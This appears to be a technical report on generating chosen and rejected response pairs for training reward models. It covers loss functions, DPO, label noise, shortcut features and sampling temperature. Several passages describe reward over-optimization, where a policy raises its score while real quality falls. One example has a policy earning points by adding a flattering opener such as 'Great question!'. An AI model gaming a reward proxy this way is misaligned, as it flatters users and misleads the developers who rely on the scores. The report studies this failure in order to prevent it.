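# How to Generate Response Pairs for Training Reward Models: Sampling Temperature, Other Model Versions and Deliberately Poor Responses

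## Reward models, response pairs and where the responses come from

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use these scores for qualities that nobody knows how to state as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful. They train the reward model on response pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label that marks one as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response).

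Developers collect comparisons instead of grades for a practical reason. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained grades, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. But a comparison carries information only about the two responses in it. More generally, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that how developers build the dataset determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. If no pair sets a true explanation against a false one, nothing in training directly teaches the reward model to tell them apart.

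A response pair for the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" might contain two equally fluent answers. One is that air molecules scatter blue light much more strongly than red, so blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky. The other is that the sky reflects the colour of the sea. The scattering answer should be the chosen response, and it will be if the labeller knows some physics or looks it up. However, another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that labellers may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

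### The Bradley-Terry loss

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Start from a language model, add a small linear layer, and let that layer turn the model's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) into a single score. Training then needs a rule that converts two scores and a label into an error to reduce. The standard rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which makes the probability that a judge prefers one item depend only on the difference between the two scores. For one pair the loss is

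$$-\log \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the scattering answer 2.0 and the sea answer 0.5. The margin is 1.5, its sigmoid gives a probability of about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20 (with natural logarithms). If the scores were swapped, the margin would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, usually in a single pass through the data, because further passes tend to overfit.

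Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would produce the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so a score means nothing on its own. A reward model can shift all its scores for one prompt by the same amount without changing the loss.

### What the scores are for, and how they fail

The policy is the language model whose responses the reward model will score. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-*n* sampling uses the reward model without further training the policy, by sampling *n* responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Lambert describes how developers now train heavily on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer in place of a reward model. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, still ends with a stage that combines such checks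 with reward models trained on preferences.

Both uses optimize for the score, which is only a proxy for quality. Over-optimization occurs when this goes so far that scores keep rising while real quality falls. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observed it in a model trained to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized several policies against one reward model, each more strongly than the last, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

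Human labels are too expensive for measuring this finely, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled pairs, they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then they optimized against a proxy while tracking the gold score. They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing *d* for the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

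$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning,}$$

where α and β are constants that depend on, among other things, the size of the reward model and of its dataset. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola. It peaks at *d* = α/2β, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues explain that this keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting model, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings. More training data did help, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons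 the proxy reward models were barely better than chance.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each could achieve. The gain grew roughly as the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. This is very slow, since √(log *M*) rises by only about 40% over the whole range, a 500-fold increase in data. However, all of their responses came from one fixed model at one temperature setting, and their theory assumes that responses are chosen for comparison without information about their quality. The result therefore describes the return on more pairs of the same sort and is little guide to how much better-chosen pairs could help. Aouad and colleagues list adaptive collection of comparisons as future work.

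### On-policy, off-policy and DPO

A reward model scores the policy's responses, so it matters whether its training pairs resemble those responses. On-policy responses come from the current policy and off-policy responses from anything else. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, count human demonstrations, other models' outputs and the outputs of earlier versions of the same policy as off-policy. A response that starts out on-policy can therefore become off-policy after the next round of training. They distinguish this from offline versus online training, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing.

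Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of training a reward model. In one, they used only samples from the original language model. In the other, they kept collecting labels on new samples from the policy as it trained, and retrained the reward model 19 more times. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy from the second condition 71% of the time. The two conditions gave almost the same results on two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. The researchers suggest that the style tasks may need very little data.

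Much of the other evidence on pairs comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a way to train the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the reinforcement-learning objective with the drift penalty, whose best possible policy has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(*r*/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. (This β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the one above.) Solving for the reward gives

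$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where π is the policy, π<sub>ref</sub> the starting model, *x* the prompt and *y* the response. The awkward term *Z*(*x*), which comes from the rescaling, depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels, and what remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

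$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO contains an implicit reward model, in which a response's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. If β = 0.1 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to give the scattering answer, and half as likely to give the sea answer, the implicit rewards are about 0.30 and −0.07. The margin is then 0.37 and the loss about 0.53.

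DPO and reward-model training use the same pairs and the same form of loss, but a DPO result does not automatically hold for a separate reward model. In DPO, the same network ranks and writes responses, so a pair can help or hurt by changing what the network writes, even if the ranking it teaches is sound. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, DPO on a 9-billion-parameter model's own responses beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings, while pairs from a different model gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. These results are good evidence about DPO but only weak evidence about reward models. Over-optimization does seem to occur in both kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type training, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the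 gold score.

### Building the dataset

A preference dataset takes five steps:

1. Pick the prompts.
2. Generate responses to each prompt.
3. Choose which two responses to compare.
4. Label the pair. People can do this, or another model acting as judge, or the label can follow from how the pair came about, as when someone has deliberately made one response worse.
5. Train the reward model on the result.

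This report covers how to generate the responses and choose between them. There are three main ways to get two responses that differ usefully.

One way to get a pair of responses is to sample a single model twice. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the temperature is high enough, the same model may give the scattering answer on one attempt and the sea answer on the next.

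Another way to get a pair is to draw the two responses from different models, or from a model and a copy of it saved earlier in training. The weaker or less trained model is more likely to give the worse response.

A developer can also produce the poor response on purpose, for instance by instructing a model to explain the colour of the sky fluently but give a false cause. The developer then already knows which response to label as worse, provided the model followed the instruction.

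### Where the 2020 summaries came from

The summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues combined several of these sources. For each Reddit post, they collected summaries from the current policy, the initial policy (a model trained only to imitate human summaries) and various baselines, along with the reference summary by the post's author. They sent batches of pairs to labellers, retrained the reward model on all the labels so far, trained new policies against it and sampled again. Some of the summaries were the highest-scoring of *n* samples under an earlier reward model.

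They say they had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample. They used whatever seemed best at the time, and thought a simpler, more systematic approach could probably replicate the results. According to their published list of sources, about 44% of the roughly 65,000 comparisons behind the final reward model include a human reference summary, 41% compare two samples from one policy, and 15% compare samples from two different policies. More than half involve only the two earliest imitation-trained models and the references. Policies trained by reinforcement learning, the kind the reward model was meant to improve, appear in a little under a quarter.

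The mix also affected how often labellers agreed. When the researchers labelled pairs themselves, they agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, which paired a high-temperature sample from an imitation-trained model with a human reference. Agreement fell to about 65%, compared with 50% expected by chance, on the hardest comparisons, which paired two high-temperature samples from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning.

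## What a reward model learns from a pair

The Bradley-Terry loss takes in two responses and a label, with no record of what produced either response, but the source still affects the scores the reward model learns to give. Any feature more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones helps predict the label, so training raises the scores of responses that have it. If a developer takes every chosen response from a strong model that uses many bullet points, and every rejected response from a weak model that uses few, the reward model learns to give higher scores for bullet points as well as for better reasoning.

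### The log-ratio result

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out which score this process leads to. They consider a dataset in which the chosen response to a prompt *x* comes from one distribution, *p*<sub>chosen</sub>, and the rejected response comes from another, *p*<sub>rejected</sub>. The two draws are independent once the prompt is fixed. The score that minimizes the expected loss is then

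$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y \mid x)},$$

plus any constant that depends only on the prompt. A response gets a high score if it is much more typical of the chosen source than of the rejected source.

The derivation is short. Two responses *a* and *b* can appear together in two ways: *a* chosen and *b* rejected, or the reverse. Among all the pairs that contain both, the odds that *a* is the chosen one are

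$$\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(a)\,p_{\text{rejected}}(b)}{p_{\text{chosen}}(b)\,p_{\text{rejected}}(a)} = \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(a)/p_{\text{rejected}}(a)}{p_{\text{chosen}}(b)/p_{\text{rejected}}(b)}.$$

The logarithm of these odds is a number that depends only on *a* minus a number that depends only on *b*. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this form, so it can match the odds exactly, and the loss is lowest when it does. This is the ideal result of training, which assumes unlimited pairs and a network flexible enough to represent the ratio.

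The formula has no term for quality, so quality affects the score only to the extent that it makes a response more likely under the source of the chosen responses. If a developer always labels the strong model's response as the winner, the ideal reward model is a detector of the strong model's text.

This changes when a judge reads both responses. Suppose both come from the same model at the same temperature, and the judge's preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with the judge's own scores. The probability of sampling *a* and *b* together is the same whichever wins, so it cancels from the odds and leaves only the judge's preference. The chosen and rejected responses are not independent, because the judge compared them, but the reward model can still recover the judge's scores. This is consistent with the theorem, because independence is sufficient for a Bradley-Terry fit but not necessary.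 The source of the responses then matters because it determines which responses the judge compares.

The log-ratio formula can fail when the two responses depend on each other. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a chosen response made by editing the rejected one. There may then be no set of scores that matches the preferences in the data. Training instead finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to those preferences, measured by average KL divergence, with frequent pairs counting for more.

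They tested this on artificial preferences that no Bradley-Terry model could match, but for which the best-fitting one was known. With 131,072 pairs, the learned scores converged on that model about as well as in a control condition, but the predicted preference probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 in the control. More data brings the reward model closer to the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model but cannot remove the error in that model.

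### What a style marker is worth

Suppose 60% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones open with "Great question!", and the two responses in a pair are independent. Opening with the phrase multiplies the ratio in the formula by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and not doing so multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. The phrase therefore raises the score by log 3 − log ½ = log 6, or about 1.79 points.

A count of pairs gives the same answer. In 100 pairs, one would expect:

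| Where the phrase appears | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both responses | 12 |
| Chosen response only | 48 |
| Rejected response only | 8 |
| Neither response | 32 |

In the 56 pairs where only one response has the phrase, the response with the phrase is chosen 48 times (85.7%). A margin of log 6 gives the same probability, 6/7, under the Bradley-Terry model.

This calculation did not depend on whether the phrase makes a response better, and the same method gives the value of a real merit such as correctness. Suppose that 90% of chosen and 60% of rejected responses explain the colour of the sky correctly. Being correct then raises the score by log(0.9/0.6) − log(0.1/0.4) = log 6, the same amount as the phrase. If the phrase and the correct explanation occur independently within each source, the ideal reward model gives equal scores to a correct answer without the phrase and a wrong answer with it.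 A feature that predicts the label in training but does not make a response better, like this phrase, is a shortcut. A policy trained against this reward model can gain 1.79 points by adding the phrase's two words.

The figure of log 6 assumes that whether the phrase appears in one response is independent of whether it appears in the other. If the developer instead makes each rejected response by rewriting the chosen one, sometimes deleting the phrase but never adding it, and the shares stay at 60% and 20%, then 20 pairs in 100 have the phrase in both responses, 40 have it only in the chosen response, and none have it only in the rejected response. The phrase then predicts the label perfectly whenever the two responses differ in it, and its value in the score will keep growing for as long as training continues. If the phrase never appeared in both responses of a pair, 60 pairs would have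 it only in the chosen response and 20 only in the rejected one, which would make it worth log 3, or about 1.10. Counting the pairs in which a feature appears in only one response is therefore a better way to look for shortcuts in a dataset than comparing the feature's overall frequencies.

Developers can also look for shortcuts after training. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a test that rewrites the chosen response to neutralize its formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, leaves the rejected response unchanged, and recomputes the margin. If the chosen response is correct and has the phrase, and the rejected response is wrong and lacks it, the margin is about 3.58, and deleting the phrase cuts it to 1.79. If the rejected response had the phrase too, deleting it from the chosen response would cut the margin from 1.79 to zero, and the preference would flip if the chosen response's advantage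 in content were any smaller. Models also have recognizable styles, which matters when the two responses come from different models.

### Why easy pairs soon stop helping

The log-ratio result describes where training would end. During training, a pair's contribution depends on the gradient of its loss, which determines how far each parameter moves. Apart from its sign, which only sets the direction, this gradient is the gradient of the margin multiplied by a weight of 1 − sigmoid(margin).

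| Current margin | Probability given to the label | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

A pair that the reward model ranks the wrong way round has a weight close to 1. A pair at margin 0 has about 75 times the weight of a pair at margin 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "implicit hard-example mining", because training concentrates on the pairs that the model has not yet ranked confidently, without anyone picking them out. A good answer paired with gibberish contributes for a short while and then adds almost nothing.

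This is a problem when a margin grows for a bad reason. Suppose that the reward model picks up "Great question!" early in training and adds four points to the score of any response containing it. Every pair in which only the chosen response has the phrase now has a weight of about 0.018, if the rest of the two responses adds nothing to the margin yet. Even if the responses in those pairs also differ in correctness, the model now learns little about correctness from them. It has to learn that mostly from the 52 pairs in 100 where the phrase is in both responses, in neither, or only in the rejected one. In a dataset where style alone separates the two sources, there are hardly any pairs like that, so the training loss would be very low even though the model had learned little about correctness.

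### Close pairs and noisy labels

The closest pairs keep their weight during training because their margins start near zero and stay there. That doesn't necessarily make them the best pairs, because the weight only measures how much a pair changes the model, and the change is in the right direction only if the label is correct.

Meta's work on its Llama 2 chat models in 2023 shows how fast labels lose their value as responses get closer. Annotators picked the better of two responses and also recorded how much better it was. On held-out pairs, the reward model for helpfulness agreed with the annotators this often:

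| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The low accuracy in the last row is partly due to less reliable labels, since annotators also agreed less with one another when the responses were similar. If only 55% of the labels on such pairs match what most annotators would choose, no reward model can be expected to score much above 55% against them. The share of pairs in this bottom category also rose sharply during the project, because the chat models more often produced two equally good responses as they improved.

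Label noise weakens the training signal. Suppose the label on a pair is right with probability *q*. A right label pushes the margin up with weight 1 − sigmoid(margin), and a wrong one pushes it down with weight sigmoid(margin), so the average push is *q* − sigmoid(margin). At margin 0, this is 0.45 if *q* is 0.95, but only 0.05 if *q* is 0.55. In the noisier case, 55 out of 100 labels push the margin up and 45 push it down, so the developer pays for 100 labels to get the net effect of ten.

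*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a simulation of training on ambiguous pairs. For between 10% and 80% of the artificial pairs, the researchers set the probability that the label would favour one response to between 0.4 and 0.6. The more pairs they changed, the worse the reward model did on clean test data, and the more its performance varied from run to run. Because the ambiguous pairs replaced clear ones, the simulation measures the effect of using part of a fixed labelling budget on pairs whose labels are nearly random. It does not show that pairs with a subtle but definite right answer do any harm.

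Such pairs are common. Two programs may be identical except for one bug, and then anyone who runs them can label the pair reliably. These are hard pairs, in which the responses are close in quality or the worse one looks good on the surface. They have a different problem, which Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, identified in the gradient. Write *h* for the internal representation that the reward model's final linear layer turns into a score. For that layer, the size of the update from one pair is exactly

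$$(1 - \text{sigmoid}(\text{margin})) \times \lVert h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rVert,$$

and a similar expression gives an upper bound for the rest of the network. If the model represents two responses almost identically, the second factor is tiny and the pair has little effect, even when the model ranks it wrongly. A misranked pair at margin −1 and distance 1 produces an update of 0.73. A correctly ranked pair at margin 1 and distance 10 produces one of 2.7.

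Xie and colleagues found this pattern in RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Pairs in the reasoning category had the most similar representations and the smallest gradients. To correct for this, they divided each pair's loss by the distance between its two representations, relative to a running average. Across four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on the reasoning category rose by 3 to 8 points and average accuracy by 1 to 2, though chat or safety scores fell slightly in some settings. So training with the standard loss leaves some of the information in subtle pairs unused, at least for the 2- and 3-billion-parameter models in these experiments.

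### Putting the degree of preference into the loss

Meta also used the annotators' ratings during training. It subtracted a term *m* from the margin, so that the loss became

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

In the stronger of two versions, *m* was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the rest. A "significantly better" pair with a margin of 2 then has a gradient weight of 0.73 instead of 0.12, so clear pairs keep contributing for longer. Accuracy rose slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% overall, but fell by 0.2 points on the closest pairs. The weaker version, with terms one third the size, reached 63.0% overall. The larger terms also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Meta thought could cause trouble in reinforcement learning.

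*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a variation that multiplies the loss of a pair by 10, 3 or 1, according to how far apart the two responses are in quality. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces the two-way label with a graded one, and reports far fewer confident mistakes and lower confidence on ambiguous pairs. But when Xie and colleagues included a subtracted term in their own baselines, average accuracy fell by about a point on both models they tried, and multiplying the loss made little difference. They suspect that the reward models overfitted to noisy ratings. The evidence for putting ratings into the loss is mixed, but collecting them still seems worthwhile, because they show a developer how much of the dataset consists of pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality.

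There is also a theoretical argument for such a term. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) considers two responses so similar that every network of a given kind scores them almost equally. The loss on that pair is close to log 2 whichever response scores higher, so a network can come very near the minimum loss and still rank the pair wrongly. The paper proves that the ordinary loss gives no useful guarantee about ranking errors for networks of this kind, and that requiring a gap between scores restores the guarantee. The ordinary loss also gives a guarantee if the data are finite, the labels never conflict and the network can separate every pair, but preference labels do conflict.

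A fixed gap between scores is a problem when two responses mean the same thing, because they should get the same score. Mohri and Zhong therefore make the gap proportional to the difference in meaning, and in their experiments this version of DPO beat the ordinary one. Their method requires a smaller gap for near-identical pairs, whereas the method of Xie and colleagues gives such pairs more influence. Which method is better depends on the labels. Two programs that differ by a bug should have a lot of influence and two paraphrases of one answer should have little, but a measure of distance alone may not tell these cases apart.

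### Margin and connectivity

According to Pukdee and colleagues, the number of pairs a reward model needs depends largely on two quantities. One is the true margin, the difference between the scores that the model is supposed to learn for the two responses. The model ranks the responses correctly as long as its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself. An error of 2 can reverse the order if the true margin is 0.5, but not if it is 3.

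The other quantity is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that will matter in testing. Formally, it is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\left[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\right]}{\text{Var}_{\text{test}}(f - g)}.$$

*f* and *g* are any two different scoring functions the reward model could learn, and Δ*f* is the margin *f* gives to a pair. The numerator measures how much the two functions differ on the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they differ on test responses to the same prompt. The infimum is the worst case, where two functions give nearly the same margins on the training pairs but rank test responses differently.

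For example, suppose that every training pair contains a correct answer and an answer to a different question. Let *f* give one point for staying on topic and *g* give one point for being correct. Both functions assign a margin of 1 to every training pair, so the numerator is zero. If the test responses are all on topic but some are wrong, *f* and *g* score the wrong ones differently, so the denominator is positive. Connectivity is therefore zero, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not increase it.

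Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared error in the estimated margins. The bound is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the connectivity, and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. If the connectivity halves, it therefore takes about four times as many pairs to keep the same bound.

Increasing one of the two quantities can reduce the other. In a simulation with 16 items, the researchers varied how good the rejected responses were, from almost always terrible to almost always excellent. Connectivity was low at both extremes. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. In another simulation, they chose the rejected responses to maximize connectivity. This helped when the true margins were large, but when they were small, no improvement in connectivity could compensate. The number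 of samples a developer draws before choosing two affects both quantities.

They also measured both on real data by training a linear layer on the fixed representations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. All the tests used prompts and responses from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
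|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF lean towards safety and cover the test comparisons poorly. SHP covers them best and does better than both, despite its smaller margins. UltraFeedback combines good coverage with the largest margins and comes first, although it also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. Coverage and margins are only loosely related to the scores, since PKU-SafeRLHF scores no worse than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity and a slightly smaller margin. These are only four datasets, but connectivity seems more useful for spotting a serious mismatch between training and use than for choosing between two reasonable datasets. Measuring it also requires a sample of the responses that the reward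 model will score.

### How far DPO findings carry over

The log-ratio result, the gradient weight and the noisy-label calculation depend only on the form of the loss, so they apply to DPO as well as to separate reward models. The two differ in how changing one response's reward affects the rewards of other responses.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, isolated this difference. They trained explicit reward models (the usual, separate kind) and implicit ones from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which were always chosen, and four that disagreed. Both kinds learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still ranked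 every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

A result so far below chance means training had pushed the reworded responses in the wrong direction. This can be explained by how each kind of model computes its reward. An explicit model computes it from its internal representation of the response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the other. An implicit model computes it from the probabilities of the exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must sum to one, so making "yes" more likely as the first word can make "certainly" less likely, although they mean the same.

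With less artificial data the gap was smaller, and in one case it reversed. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured how often each kind ranked new pairs correctly:

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

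The reversal on mathematics and code has no settled explanation. When trained on mathematics instead, both kinds of model did about equally badly on new domains, at roughly 51%. The experiments did provide evidence against one popular theory, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. On a graph puzzle, implicit models identified correct solutions 99.3% of the time but could not write any.

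A later benchmark gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored 55.4, against 68.0 for a leading explicit model of the same size. But the two models were trained on different data, so the gap cannot all be attributed to the type of reward model.

DPO results about the information in pairs should therefore carry over fairly well to a separate reward model, which will also suffer if labels are close to random or if some phrase gives the chosen response away. Results about where responses should come from are less likely to carry over. DPO depends heavily on exact wording, and on-policy pairs contain the wording that the policy produces, so they probably help DPO more than they help a separate reward model. The size of that difference is hard to predict, and the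 reversal on mathematics and code suggests that even its direction may depend on the task.

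## Sampling one model twice: how to set the temperature

The simplest way to make a response pair is to give one model the same prompt twice. The reward model then cannot predict which response is labeled better from habits that distinguish one model from another, such as heavy use of bullet points. What the reward model can learn depends on how much the two responses differ, which the developer controls mainly through the temperature.

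### What temperature does to the choice of a token

At each step, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next. Sampling divides the logits *z* by the temperature *T*, and the softmax function then turns the results into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \text{softmax}(z/T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The chance that two sampled tokens are the same is the sum of the squared probabilities. If a response consists of 20 tokens sampled independently in this way, the chance that two responses are identical is that sum raised to the 20th power.

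| *T* | A | B | C | Same token | Same 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 98.7% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 76.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 51.1% | 1 in 690,000 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 38.6% | 1 in 190 million |

At *T* = 0.2, three quarters of the pairs would be useless for training because their two responses would be identical. At *T* = 1, almost no pairs would be exact duplicates.

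Real text is less regular than this. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are nearly certain at any reasonable temperature, while a few have many plausible options. Once two responses differ in one token, everything after it can differ too, so long responses are rarely identical. But they often give the same answer in slightly different words, and a labeller then has no good reason to prefer either.

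### Too low and too high

When two low-temperature responses differ in substance, they tend to make hard pairs, because both are close to the model's most likely output. Such a pair is valuable if one response contains a definite mistake, but if both are acceptable, the label is close to random.

Raising the temperature makes responses more varied, but it also sharply increases the chance of sampling a senseless token. A model's vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them senseless at any given point. Suppose one sensible token has a logit 20 higher than each of 100,000 senseless ones. The chance of picking a senseless token is 0.02% at *T* = 1, 0.6% at *T* = 1.2, 14% at *T* = 1.5 and 82% at *T* = 2. A response of 200 tokens, each sampled under these conditions, has a 4% chance of containing at least one senseless token at *T* = 1 and a 68% chance at *T* = 1.2.

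Developers often limit the damage with top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set share, such as 90%, and drops the rest. In this example, a 90% cut-off removes every senseless token at *T* = 1. It fails at *T* = 2 if it is applied after the temperature, as it usually is, because the sensible token then has a probability of only 18% and senseless tokens make up most of the 90%. Min-p sampling, which drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, would still work at *T* = 2. The same temperature can therefore give very different text under different cut-offs, so a developer who copies a temperature from a published recipe should also copy the cut-off.

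Incoherent responses are of little use because pairs that contain them soon stop contributing to training, and the policy will rarely write such text. The reward model can still look successful because it will rank held-out pairs of the same kind almost perfectly.

Hsu, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding by Trying*, measured both ends of this trade-off on an unusual kind of response. They wanted a model to write better search queries for questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. For each question they sampled several queries, scored each by how well it retrieved the right articles, and made a pair from any two queries with different scores. The number of pairs therefore shows how often the samples differed in a way that mattered. These are the results on HotpotQA, one of their two question sets:

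| Temperature | Pairs | Questions with at least one top-scoring query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44,705 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 55,564 | 39.4% |
| 0.7 | 69,361 | 43.9% |
| 1.35 | 92,264 | 46.3% |
| 2.0 | 81,017 | 41.0% |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.35 doubled the number of usable pairs and made it more likely that one of the queries was excellent. Both figures fell at 2.0. On the other question set, HoVer, the number of pairs was still rising at 2.0, but the share of questions with a top-scoring query had peaked between 0.5 and 0.7. So the best temperature differed between the two question sets, although the task was the same, and it also depended on whether the aim was more pairs or better queries.

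### Harder wrong answers, up to a point

Temperature also affects how hard it is to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, took up an idea from search engines, where a ranking system learns most from irrelevant documents that look relevant. They trained Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with three rounds of DPO on grade-school word problems. The chosen response was always a correct solution. The rejected response came from one of four sources, in order of increasing difficulty:

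1. A response to an unrelated prompt from a general dataset.
2. A response to a different word problem.
3. A wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at *T* = 1.
4. A wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at *T* = 0.7.

Each successive step produced a more accurate model. A model can easily reject a response to another prompt by its topic or numbers, without checking any arithmetic. It has to evaluate the reasoning only when the wrong answer is to the same problem. The last step, from *T* = 1 to *T* = 0.7, probably helps because sampling at a lower temperature produces mistakes that are likely under the generating model, such as a plausible slip in an otherwise sound solution.

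These results are from DPO, where part of the benefit may come from making the policy's own frequent mistakes rarer. A separate reward model would not get that benefit. Wrong answers should still work better than unrelated ones for training a reward model, but it is less certain that *T* = 0.7 would still work better than *T* = 1.

Word problems also have answers that a program can check, so the labels stay correct however similar the two responses are. Chat responses lack such answers, and lowering the temperature for them eventually stops helping. Jin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), on pairs sampled at a range of temperatures and labeled by an existing reward model. Results improved as the temperature fell to about 0.9 for Gemma and 1 for Mistral, then got worse because repeated samples were largely identical and the chosen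 and rejected responses could no longer be told apart.

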